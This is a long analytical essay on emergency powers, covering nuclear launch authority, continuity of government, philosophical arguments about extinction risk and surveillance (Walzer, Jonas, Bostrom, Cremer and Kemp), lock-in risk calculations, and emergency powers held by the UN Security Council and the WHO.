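An enemy is unlikely to find the submarine, so the British prime minister has time to think about the letter of last resort, and the submarine's commander has time to find out what has happened. Eisenhower's commanders might have had only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But the prime minister has to decide without knowing who will attack or why, and Parliament never learns what the letter said.

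### Continuity of government

Continuity of government refers to plans for preserving lawful authority after an attack or disaster kills or isolates officeholders. In the United States, the vice president is first in line to take over the presidency. A 1947 law puts the speaker of the House next, followed by the senior senator of the majority party and then the cabinet. The line has 18 people today.

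Officials did not always plan to follow the legal order of presidential succession. In March 1964 the vice presidency was vacant, so the speaker of the House was next in line. But notes of a meeting that month, which Burr published, say that without a president or vice president, the power to use nuclear weapons would pass to the defence secretary. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*, it is unknown who could order a response if all the lawful successors died.

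Surviving officials also need somewhere to work. The government built bunkers at Mount Weather in Virginia for civilian officials and at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania for the military, and it keeps a flying command post ready to take off within minutes. Congress had a secret bunker under a hotel in West Virginia until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992.

Congress remains harder to replace than the president. A 2005 law gives states up to 49 days to hold special elections if more than 100 House seats are vacant. A president could therefore govern for seven weeks with much of the House missing, when checks on presidential power would matter most.

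Presidential emergency action documents are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials prepare for the president to sign in an emergency. They date from Eisenhower's time, and there were more than 50 in the late 2010s. The government has never released one, and the legal arguments behind the current versions also remain secret. Declassified memos about the early versions describe plans to suspend habeas corpus, detain people on lists of suspects, censor the news and impose martial law. Records from George W. Bush's presidency show that officials revised the documents after September 2001.

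A draft has no force until a president signs it, and lawyers can examine it more carefully in calm times than during an attack. Officials can easily justify keeping a bunker's location secret, but it is much harder to justify hiding a claim that the president may detain citizens without trial, because courts and Congress need to test that claim before he acts on it.

Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff, who wrote *The Government of Emergency* (2021), emphasise a more public side of American planning. In the survey by Brodocz and colleagues, they describe how officials use scenarios, models and exercises to work out which powers to write into emergency statutes. Such planning produced some of the tools used for COVID-19, including emergency authorisation for new drugs and the category of "essential workers". They contrast this with the detentions after September 2001, for which they say the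 president simply took the authority.

The secret drafts complicate Collier and Lakoff's account, because plans for martial law existed alongside the statutes. In a national exercise in June 1955, Eisenhower responded to imaginary attacks on dozens of cities by proclaiming mock martial law across the country. Collier and Lakoff also doubt that the statutory system will last without public support. Since the pandemic, some American states have reduced their health officials' emergency powers, which could leave those officials less prepared for the next crisis.

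### Dictatorship and consent

Clinton Rossiter, who wanted democracies to plan for temporary dictatorship, wrote in 1948 that in the atomic age emergency powers "may well become the rule and not the exception". He thought an atomic attack would make some form of dictatorship unavoidable. He is probably right about the weeks after an attack that killed most of Congress. In peacetime, though, nuclear-armed democracies have kept their elections, parliaments and courts. They have permanently given very few people the power to make one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, without the separate declaration or end date that Rossiter required.

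Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. In her view, a constitution makes war difficult by requiring the legislature to vote for it and large numbers of citizens to agree to fight it. A president with nuclear weapons needs neither kind of consent, so he can kill millions of people as if he were an absolute monarch. She concludes that a democracy has to give these weapons up.

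Defenders of deterrence reply that the weapons prevent the wars Scarry fears, and that a democracy without them would be at the mercy of armed dictatorships. They can also say that citizens consent in advance by electing the president and the Congress that pays for the arsenal. The President and the Bomb summarises a report that calls nuclear use "the ultimate expression of the popular will".

The argument that citizens consented in advance is a weak answer to Scarry, since a vote to fund missiles is not a vote for a particular war. In a 2023 poll cited by Knight-Boyle, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The deterrence argument is stronger, but it would justify keeping the weapons, not letting one person use them first. Requiring Congress to approve a first strike would meet part of Scarry's objection without disarming anyone, though there would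 still be no time to get consent for retaliation.

### Which lessons apply to other threats

Much of the American system works only because planners know the weapon and the likely enemies. Satellites detect the heat of rockets, missile flight times limit the time available to respond, and attack plans list targets in particular countries. Deterrence also requires an enemy who fears retaliation. An engineered virus could spread for weeks before anyone noticed it, and investigators might never find out who released it.

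Other parts would help with any threat that moves faster than a legislature, as some AI incidents might. A government can decide in advance who takes over, how they prove their authority and how they communicate, and can rehearse all of it. The sociologist Sven Opitz, in the survey by Brodocz and colleagues, supports a proposal from an earlier book by Scarry that people should deliberate before an emergency and turn the results into practised habits. But "Furtherance" shows the danger of planning in secret. An order to attack a country that might have done nothing remained in force until 1968, and almost nobody outside the government knew about it and could object.

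Reducing the harm from waiting can also be safer than deciding faster. A hidden submarine does this for a British prime minister. In an epidemic, stockpiles of protective equipment could do the same, because a government that can keep hospital staff safe has more time to check a laboratory's findings before acting on them.

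## How the case changes when the threat is extinction

Continuity plans for nuclear war depend on some officials surviving to govern and some citizens surviving to obey them or vote them out. After human extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry, pay compensation or repair the constitution. Some philosophers conclude that governments may need wider powers against such threats than any emergency law now grants. Others reply that those powers could themselves cause a permanent catastrophe.

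### The argument for wider powers

After a disaster that kills half a country's people, the survivors can rebuild. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent any later generation from living. Philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters. Someone who counts only people alive today will put the loss at eight billion lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts everyone who might live in the distant future, which makes it hard to put any limit on the loss. *Democratising Risk* (2024), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, quotes his claim that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives.

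Safety usually improves when people fix the mistakes that led to an accident. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. No one would be left to do that after an extinction, so a policy to prevent it has to work the first time. People can still learn from near misses, such as the false nuclear alarm of 1979, but a new technology might not produce any.

The danger might also come from very few people. The threat of retaliation gives governments with nuclear weapons a reason to hold back, because they have cities and leaders to lose, but it does not deter a sect that wants everyone dead, itself included. The only defence against such a sect is to stop it before it acts, and for that the police need to know what it is doing.

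### Walzer and Jonas

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, gave the best-known argument that extreme danger can override even the gravest moral rules. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and set two conditions. The danger must be imminent, and it must be of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people. He thought the threat to Britain met both conditions early in the Second World War, when it stood alone against Nazi Germany and bombers were its only means of attack. He argued that deliberately bombing German cities was defensible then, but that the leaders who ordered it were still guilty of killing innocent people.

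Extinction plainly meets Walzer's condition about the kind of danger. His requirement that the danger be imminent is harder to apply, as it is in the law of derogation, because many existential risks have no predictable date. His own example, the British bombing of German cities, also shows that emergency measures can outlast the emergency. The bombing reached its height long after the supreme emergency had passed, and the large majority of the civilians it killed died when that excuse no longer applied.

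Hans Jonas, a philosopher who left Germany in 1933, did not require the threat to be imminent. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had given people the power to end humanity, and that they must therefore act so that genuine human life can continue. He wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the worse forecast when forecasts conflict, and he held that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence.

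That rule specifies what to avoid but not who may enforce it. Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the necessary sacrifices, since voters care about their present interests, and he reluctantly considered whether a well-informed tyranny would do better. But handing humanity's future to a tyrant, in the hope that he stays well informed and well meaning, looks like the kind of bet Jonas prohibited.

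### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most detailed case for new powers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning useful, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

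His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

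Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. His argument would therefore support exceptional powers against some catastrophes that most people would survive.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom's figure is a guess, but his argument requires very few such people. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

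Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need two things. One is policing good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. If software flags suspicious behaviour, an officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send police or a drone.

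He writes that if a year of this cost about $140 a person, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. With the 2019 population, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, which he justifies by noting that cameras and computing keep getting cheaper. It leaves out the value of lost privacy.

The other requirement is global governance strong enough to bind states. Some black balls, such as a weapon that gives the advantage to whoever strikes first, would tempt governments themselves. And if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, however good its reasons. Bostrom says that, as far as this argument goes, one superpower able to impose a solution on the rest would be enough.

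Bostrom thinks governments could not wait for a clear threat before building a surveillance system. The system would take many years to set up, and a blogger who worked out how to misuse a published experiment might leave the world hours or days to respond. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests a design in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it.

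Bostrom also says in the paper that he offers no judgement on whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, because he has left most of the objections aside. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". When *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another essay on the forum, accused him of offering a cure for everything, a reader replied with the same caveat.

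Cremer and Kemp criticize Bostrom's paper for opening with a box of policy implications that states the need for worldwide real-time surveillance with few of the later qualifications. Bostrom's defenders are right about what he claims, but Cremer and Kemp have a point about how others could use the paper, since an ambitious interior minister can quote the box and leave out the caveats.

### A threshold close to zero

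A simple calculation shows how the size of the loss affects the case for action. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss that some measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. Taking the measure saves p × L × e on average and costs C, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (L × e)

Suppose C is 1 and e is 0.5, so the measure averts half the loss. These numbers, and those in the calculations below, are illustrations, not estimates.

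| Loss, as a multiple of the cost of acting | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 per cent, or 1 in 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 per cent, or 1 in 500,000 |

This is a sensible rule for ordinary dangers. If a flood would do 100 times as much damage as an evacuation would cost, the government should not wait to act until the flood is more likely than not. Hydrologists can often tell a 1 per cent chance of a flood from a 4 per cent chance, so the government can use evidence to decide whether to act. The rule is harder to apply further down the table, because no one can tell whether a new laboratory technique has a one in 100,000 or a one in a million chance of causing extinction. If the loss has no limit, the threshold falls towards zero, and a minister could then justify emergency powers by describing any danger that nobody can rule out.

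If almost every claim of an extinction threat passes the test for emergency powers, the test no longer limits power. A court reviewing a declaration of emergency would have nothing to check. The same test could also justify opposite policies. One minister could ban a branch of biology because it might produce a virus that kills everyone, and the next could force laboratories to pursue it because it might produce the only vaccine against such a virus.

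Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, the tendency of a tiny chance of an enormous loss to outweigh everything else. Cremer and Kemp say they know of no consistent and practical solution. They suggest weighing a threat's size only after it passes a test of plausibility. Evidence would then matter again, though someone would still have to decide what counts as plausible.

People who worry about existential risk often answer that the probabilities are not tiny. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. If he is right, governments should do much more than they do now, even if the loss from a catastrophe is finite. But Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can check such a figure. Ord's figure also combines all existential risks, while an emergency power must be justified by the particular danger it addresses.

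*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Its premises are that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, even if nobody knows its size, and that states must not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay when the harm might be irreversible. Lawyers dispute the exact content of this precautionary principle. A risk above zero may be enough to justify safety rules that cost little and that a legislature can repeal, but it is far too weak a standard to justify detention without trial.

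### Counting the risk of lock-in

The formula treats the harm from acting as fixed. But wide powers could lead to lock-in, a political order that has become practically impossible to reverse. Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an inescapable dystopia would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived on in it, because humanity would have lost most of what it could have become. A small group might force such a world on everyone else. People might also choose one by mistake, or be unable to coordinate to leave one that nobody wanted.

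A fairer calculation puts this risk on the other side. Let p now be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future, and r the share of that chance that the powers remove. Let q be the yearly chance that the powers bring about lock-in, and w the share of the future's value that lock-in would destroy. The powers are worth having only if

p × r > q × w

The value of the future does not appear in this formula because it would multiply both sides equally. A more valuable future makes extinction and permanent tyranny worse to the same degree. So anyone who cites the size of the stakes to justify emergency powers must also count those stakes when weighing the risk that the powers will be abused.

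If p is 0.1 per cent, r is 50 per cent and q is 1 per cent, the powers save 0.05 per cent of the future's value each year.

| Share of the future lost to lock-in (w) | Yearly gain (p × r) | Yearly loss (q × w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.1 per cent | The powers cost twice what they save |
| 1 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.01 per cent | The powers save five times what they cost |

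These examples differ only in how bad a permanent regime would be, and people will disagree about that for moral as well as factual reasons. The answer changes when w is 5 per cent. If lock-in destroyed the whole value of the future, the powers would be worth having only if they caused it less than once in 2,000 years.

The value of q is also hard to estimate, since no regime has ever lasted forever. In a passage he reprinted on Econlib (2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.005 per cent a year, so the 1 per cent in the example is about 200 times as high.

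With Caplan's figure for q, the powers in the example would pass the test even if lock-in destroyed the entire future. But his figure describes the world he expects, in which a global surveillance system may never exist. The formula should use the extra risk that such a system would create, and Caplan's other work suggests that this risk could be large.

Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that the weak point of totalitarian rule is succession. A regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it. But a regime with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn about them to avoid falling behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their belief. A world government would have no neighbours, so it would not face this pressure. Caplan therefore considers movement towards one the great political danger, along with any technology that helps rulers solve the problem of succession. Others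 now raise the same worry about AI. He also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government.

The risk of lock-in depends heavily on how much of the world the emergency powers cover. National powers can ruin a country for decades, but other countries remain as refuges, critics and examples, and they can sometimes intervene, as when foreign armies ended the Nazi regime after twelve years. Bostrom also sees the danger of global powers, writing that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could show a better way. However, national powers would be least adequate against the threats he calls "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

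Caplan is biased about the other side of the formula. He thinks that most catastrophic risks apart from nuclear war are tiny, and that people underrate moderation and inaction. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six would put p nearer 0.2 per cent than 0.1 per cent, which doubles the gain from effective powers.

Bostrom has a better reply. A careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it kept a frightened government from building a worse one after an attack. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. So q should be the risk of totalitarianism with the powers minus the risk without them, which could even be negative if he is right. The argument works only if a government that already had the careful system would not build the worse one anyway,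 and nothing in the record of emergency powers makes that a safe assumption.

Emergency powers may also remove a smaller share of the risk than their supporters expect. Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that armies, powerful states and large technology companies create most of the dangerous technologies, and that the same organisations would run the surveillance. Bostrom could reply that his system would be far more thorough than any existing one, but it would still do little about a danger that came from the people in charge of it.

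The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks repression could even increase the danger. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. A novel is weak evidence for this. But if a handful of such people would be enough to do it, a system that humiliates millions could cancel its own benefits by driving only a few of them to revenge.

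### A danger that lasts

Even a 1 per cent yearly chance of lock-in becomes about a 39 per cent chance over 50 years, since the chance of avoiding it every year is 0.99 to the power of 50, or roughly 0.61. The duration of a danger can therefore matter as much as the yearly risk.

This comparison again uses invented numbers. One danger carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in a single year and then ends. Another carries a 0.1 per cent chance every year for 50 years, which adds up to nearly the same total. As before, the powers halve either danger and bring a 1 per cent yearly chance of lock-in, which would mean losing a tenth of the future.

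| | Danger lasting one year | Danger lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total chance of catastrophe without the powers | 5 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| Share of the future the powers save | 2.5 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Share of the future the powers put at risk | 0.1 per cent | 3.9 per cent |

Emergency powers suit dangers that are intense and brief, but they do more harm than good when the danger is long. In his essay on the Blog of the APA, Busk gives the example of the industries that Franklin Roosevelt's administration nationalised during the Second World War and later gave up. The war had an end that everyone could recognise.

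Many existential risks have no definite end. Once people learn how to build a deadly virus, for example, that knowledge remains a danger. Suppose a parliament responds by granting emergency powers for six months, with a sunset clause that requires a vote to renew them. When that vote comes, the danger and the arguments for the powers will be the same, so members who voted yes the first time will have no new reason to vote no. The powers could be renewed indefinitely even if everyone acts in good faith.

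Walzer meant his supreme emergency exception to cover a few desperate months of war, but he later wrote that with nuclear weapons supreme emergency had become "a permanent condition". He accepted the threat of nuclear retaliation as a bad way of coping with that condition, for lack of a better one, and so extended the exception to the whole nuclear age.

In *Weathering the Storm*, a master's dissertation at Leiden University, Le Moine (2025) calls dangers of this type protracted crises. His main example is climate change. Governments can end an ordinary crisis by driving out the invader or putting out the fire, and then life returns to normal. A protracted crisis has no identifiable end. Le Moine compares it to HIV, which doctors cannot cure but can control with lifelong treatment. He concludes that managing such a crisis has to become part of normal life.

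Le Moine uses his conclusion to argue against permanent emergency rule, though it could also be used to argue for it. He is responding to the political theorist Ross Mittiga, who has argued that a state's first duty is to meet people's basic needs, and that when a crisis threatens those needs the state may have to use power in ways its people do not find acceptable. Le Moine replies that meeting basic needs cannot be separated from using power acceptably, because how a government manages a long crisis affects whose needs it meets. A slow disaster hurts some groups long before others notice it, and a government that does not have to listen to those groups may never learn of the harm.

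The reply is stronger for climate change, whose victims can see what is happening to them, than for a secret plot to release a virus. But Mittiga's position becomes harder to defend the longer the danger lasts. People may put up with unacceptable rule for a month because they expect it to end, whereas a permanent danger would require them to put up with it for life.

### Democracy as a safeguard

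Cremer and Kemp want citizens to decide which existential risks to take and which measures to accept. They write that existential risk is the perfect excuse for the "stomp reflex", the tendency of governments to abuse emergency powers in a crisis. They recommend that citizens' assemblies debate proposed measures and that a wider public approve them. They think this would be fairer, because everyone's future is at stake, and more accurate, because in some models diverse groups solve problems better than groups of similar experts. They also expect voters to reject the most extreme ideas, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

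They support this with evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and with surveys that find little public support for using nuclear weapons. Yet the United States was a democracy when it gave one person the power to launch them. Large majorities in France's parliament renewed the country's state of emergency, and Bostrom expects the public to welcome the surveillance system he describes once a few cities have been destroyed. An assembly of citizens that would probably stop a reckless plan in calm times might demand one the week after an attack.

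Secrecy is a further problem. In Bostrom's imagined history, where nuclear bombs are easy to make, the physicist Leo Szilard realises that anybody could build one. He can't explain why governments should ban the research without giving away the method, but few people will believe him if he doesn't explain. The same problem could arise in a public debate about a dangerous biological discovery. A small group of elected representatives could examine the evidence in private with their own scientific advisers, though most citizens would then have to trust them.

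Cremer and Kemp's other main objection is that the argument for surveillance leaves out the obvious alternative of not developing the dangerous technology further. Bostrom doubts that societies could give up technological development in general, and Ord fears that renouncing further progress would itself waste humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp think this traps people into either accepting dangerous inventions and the surveillance that goes with them, or counting a safer and simpler future as a catastrophe. They point out that states have restrained themselves before. After the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned hostile uses of weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined.

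Giving up a weapon that worked poorly was probably easier than giving up one that wins wars. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom favours discouraging particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and Cremer and Kemp do not want to halt all technology.

### Rules made in advance

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the areas where a black ball seems most likely. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, license amateur genetic engineering and protect whistleblowers. A small number of closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Ćirković would add a systematic map of future technologies, to identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Critics will say such a map is impossible to make, and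 it would also help people who want to misuse those technologies find them.

Legislatures can adopt most of these rules by ordinary law, just as they can close dangerous laboratories, and the rules burden far fewer people than universal surveillance does. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules removed only 20 per cent of the 0.1 per cent yearly risk, but carried a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of a lock-in that would lose a tenth of the future's value. Their expected benefit would be twenty times their expected harm. The case for adding universal surveillance would then depend on how much further it reduced the risk.

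Standing rules are also a form of normalisation, as a critic of emergency powers might object, because they are permanent from the start. Some of them could also grow. For example, a licensing office for laboratories could end up deciding which scientists may work at all. But legislators who openly adopt a permanent rule can debate it as permanent, whereas France first accepted its house searches as a temporary measure.

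Standing rules can also shorten an emergency. If someone published the recipe for a deadly virus, companies that already screened DNA orders could add its genetic sequence to their lists by the next morning, and the police could look for one kind of order instead of watching a whole population. Such a list would not have helped against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom accepts that partial measures would fail against such a weapon, and it is the one case where his surveillance system has no obvious substitute.

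## Emergency powers in international organisations

A country that screens every order for synthetic DNA is still exposed to viruses made in countries that don't. Problems like this led Bostrom to argue for global governance strong enough to bind states. But domestic emergency law shifts authority to an executive that already commands police, an army and a treasury, and no such executive exists above states. Governments have given parts of that role to different international officials and kept nearly all the means of enforcement for themselves.

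| Who | Can declare | Can order | If a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | A threat to the peace | Sanctions, which bind every UN member | It can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member objects |
| Director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) | An international health emergency | Nothing, but can make recommendations | No penalty |
| UN secretary-general | Nothing, but can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention | Nothing | No penalty |

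### The Security Council

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council act once it finds a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and no court can annul the Council's finding. All UN members must carry out its decisions, even where another treaty requires otherwise. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

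The UN Security Council can use its emergency powers when it finds a threat to international peace and security, a condition flexible enough to cover most global dangers. In September 2014, it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat. The veto is a larger obstacle to action than this condition. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Council took until July 2020 to call for a ceasefire because China and the United States disagreed over whether the text should mention the WHO. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that treated climate change as a security risk.

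The Council made its most ambitious use of Chapter VII after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, Resolution 1373 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. Resolution 1540, in 2004, required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. Earlier resolutions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but these two applied everywhere and had no end date.

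Critics objected that fifteen governments had made law for more than 190. Resolution 1373 also required laws against terrorism without defining the term, so a government could use those laws against peaceful opponents. Defenders replied that both votes were unanimous and that a treaty would have taken years and left gaps. The defence is stronger for Resolution 1540, because a single country without the required laws could become a base for building a weapon. But the permanent members could agree on both resolutions because neither limited their arsenals. The Council could probably act quickly against a sect making a virus, but not against a permanent member's weapons laboratory.

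### Declaring a health emergency

The International Health Regulations bind almost every state. They set out how an outbreak becomes a "public health emergency of international concern":

1. A government that detects an unusual outbreak considers whether its effects are serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
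2. The director-general consults that government and a committee of outside experts.
3. The director-general declares an emergency if the event is extraordinary, endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The committee only advises. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although most of his committee was against it.
4. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

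The declaration obliges states to do very little. They must watch for outbreaks and share information whether or not an emergency has been declared. A state that disrupts travel or trade more than the WHO advises must report this within 48 hours and explain why. When the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, it advised against travel restrictions, but dozens of governments imposed them.

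Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for an infectious disease that meets the test above and four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require faster and fairer international action involving whole governments and societies. The new level strengthens the case for sharing vaccines and money, but does not let the WHO order a lockdown or close a border. The United States nevertheless rejected the amendments as a threat to its sovereignty, and left the WHO in January 2026.

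In the WHO system, as in the Roman procedure, the person who declares an emergency does not receive the emergency powers. The director-general therefore gains little by declaring an emergency needlessly, but also cannot make anyone respond to a real one.

### Powers kept and powers rolled back

International organisations sometimes exceed the powers that states have given them. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied six cases in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019). In his account, officials or member governments claim that a crisis makes exceptional action necessary, then widen the organisation's authority and its freedom to use it, and they succeed if enough states accept the change.

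Kreuder-Sonnen thinks that what happens to an international organisation's emergency powers after it has used them depends on who wins the argument over whether they were proportionate to the danger. If defenders of the powers win, the organisation writes them into its rules, which he calls a ratchet. If critics win, the powers are cut back or made subject to controls. He finds that this explains the outcomes better than the organisation's formal design or the relative power of its members.

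In 2003, during the outbreak of the lung disease SARS, WHO Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Beijing, Toronto and other places. No rule gave her clear authority to do this, and Canada protested. But the outbreak ended within months, and many governments credited the WHO. In 2005 member states revised the International Health Regulations to let the director-general declare emergencies, issue recommendations and use reports from sources other than governments.

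In 2009 Margaret Chan used the new power for the first time, over swine flu. The WHO also declared a pandemic, which activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed. The disease proved milder than feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses. Critics learned that some of the WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies, and that the WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee secret. The WHO later began publishing committee members' names and interests, and in 2013 it loosened the link between its pandemic phases and what governments should do.

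The two diseases also differed, apart from the arguments made about them. SARS killed about a tenth of the people known to have caught it, so strong measures were easier to defend. Kreuder-Sonnen can reply that facts persuade people only when somebody uses them well, but then it is hard to test whether persuasion or the disease decided the outcome. The swine flu rollback was also partial, because the director-general kept the power to declare an emergency.

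### Is it really emergency rule?

Jonathan White of the London School of Economics made a similar argument about the European Union in *Politics of Last Resort* (2019). His main case is the eurozone debt crisis, when governments and European institutions lent money to Greece and other states on condition that they cut spending. White describes emergency rule there as "informally co-produced by the many", with no single dictator. In his account, ministers, central bankers and officials cite urgency to keep decisions away from parliaments.

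In a published forum on the two books, Heupel and colleagues debated whether "emergency" is the right word. Astrid Séville thinks "crisis" would be more accurate, because none of the recent cases suspended the whole legal order or revealed a ruler above the law. She adds that constant talk of exceptions encourages people to want a heroic leader. Jens Steffek objects that Schmitt meant an actual struggle for survival, won by whoever could coerce the others. International organisations cannot coerce anyone in that way, so he argues that an emergency in these books becomes a style of persuasion.

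In their introduction to the forum, Kreuder-Sonnen and White answer that emergency politics includes breaking rules as well as the rhetoric that excuses it, and that looking only for a single dictator would miss authority that many institutions share. This answer fits the Security Council well, since after 2001 it had people's bank accounts frozen worldwide without a hearing. It fits the WHO less well, because the WHO mostly gives advice. Séville herself notes that international bodies lack strong courts like those that restrained Germany's pandemic measures.

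Mathias Koenig-Archibugi accepts that international emergency politics harms democracy but questions White's explanation that executives escaped their voters' control. He argues that Germany's government followed its voters closely, and cites a survey from early 2012 in which Germans opposed bailout payments by 61 to 28 per cent. He also cites a comparison of 24 countries in which governments took a harder line where more of the public favoured spending cuts, while the exposure of a country's banks to other states' debts made no reliable difference.

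Koenig-Archibugi therefore asks which people get to rule. German voters could punish their chancellor for being generous to Greece, but Greeks could not punish her for being strict. A global emergency authority would raise the same problem on a larger scale, much as the two million people below the dam would outvote the few thousand in the valley.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal made the first serious attempt to create a stronger authority. It proposed an international agency that would control uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. States would be limited to safe uses of atomic energy. If one seized a plant, the others would have a clear warning and time to react.

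President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first, and wanted to keep the veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without the consent of the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

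Acheson thought Baruch's demand about the veto was a mistake. Seriously punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop the other powers from fighting one. Baruch's defenders say that an agreement without penalties would have been worthless. Dropping the demand might not have saved the plan, since Stalin was already building a bomb and would have had to admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs.

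### The Emergency Platform

In March 2023, UN secretary-general António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies, banks and companies together after a "complex global shock", such as a pandemic, a large biological attack or a breakdown of the internet. It would have had no permanent staff and no power to give orders. But the General Assembly would have authorised the secretary-general in advance to activate it for a limited period after consulting states.

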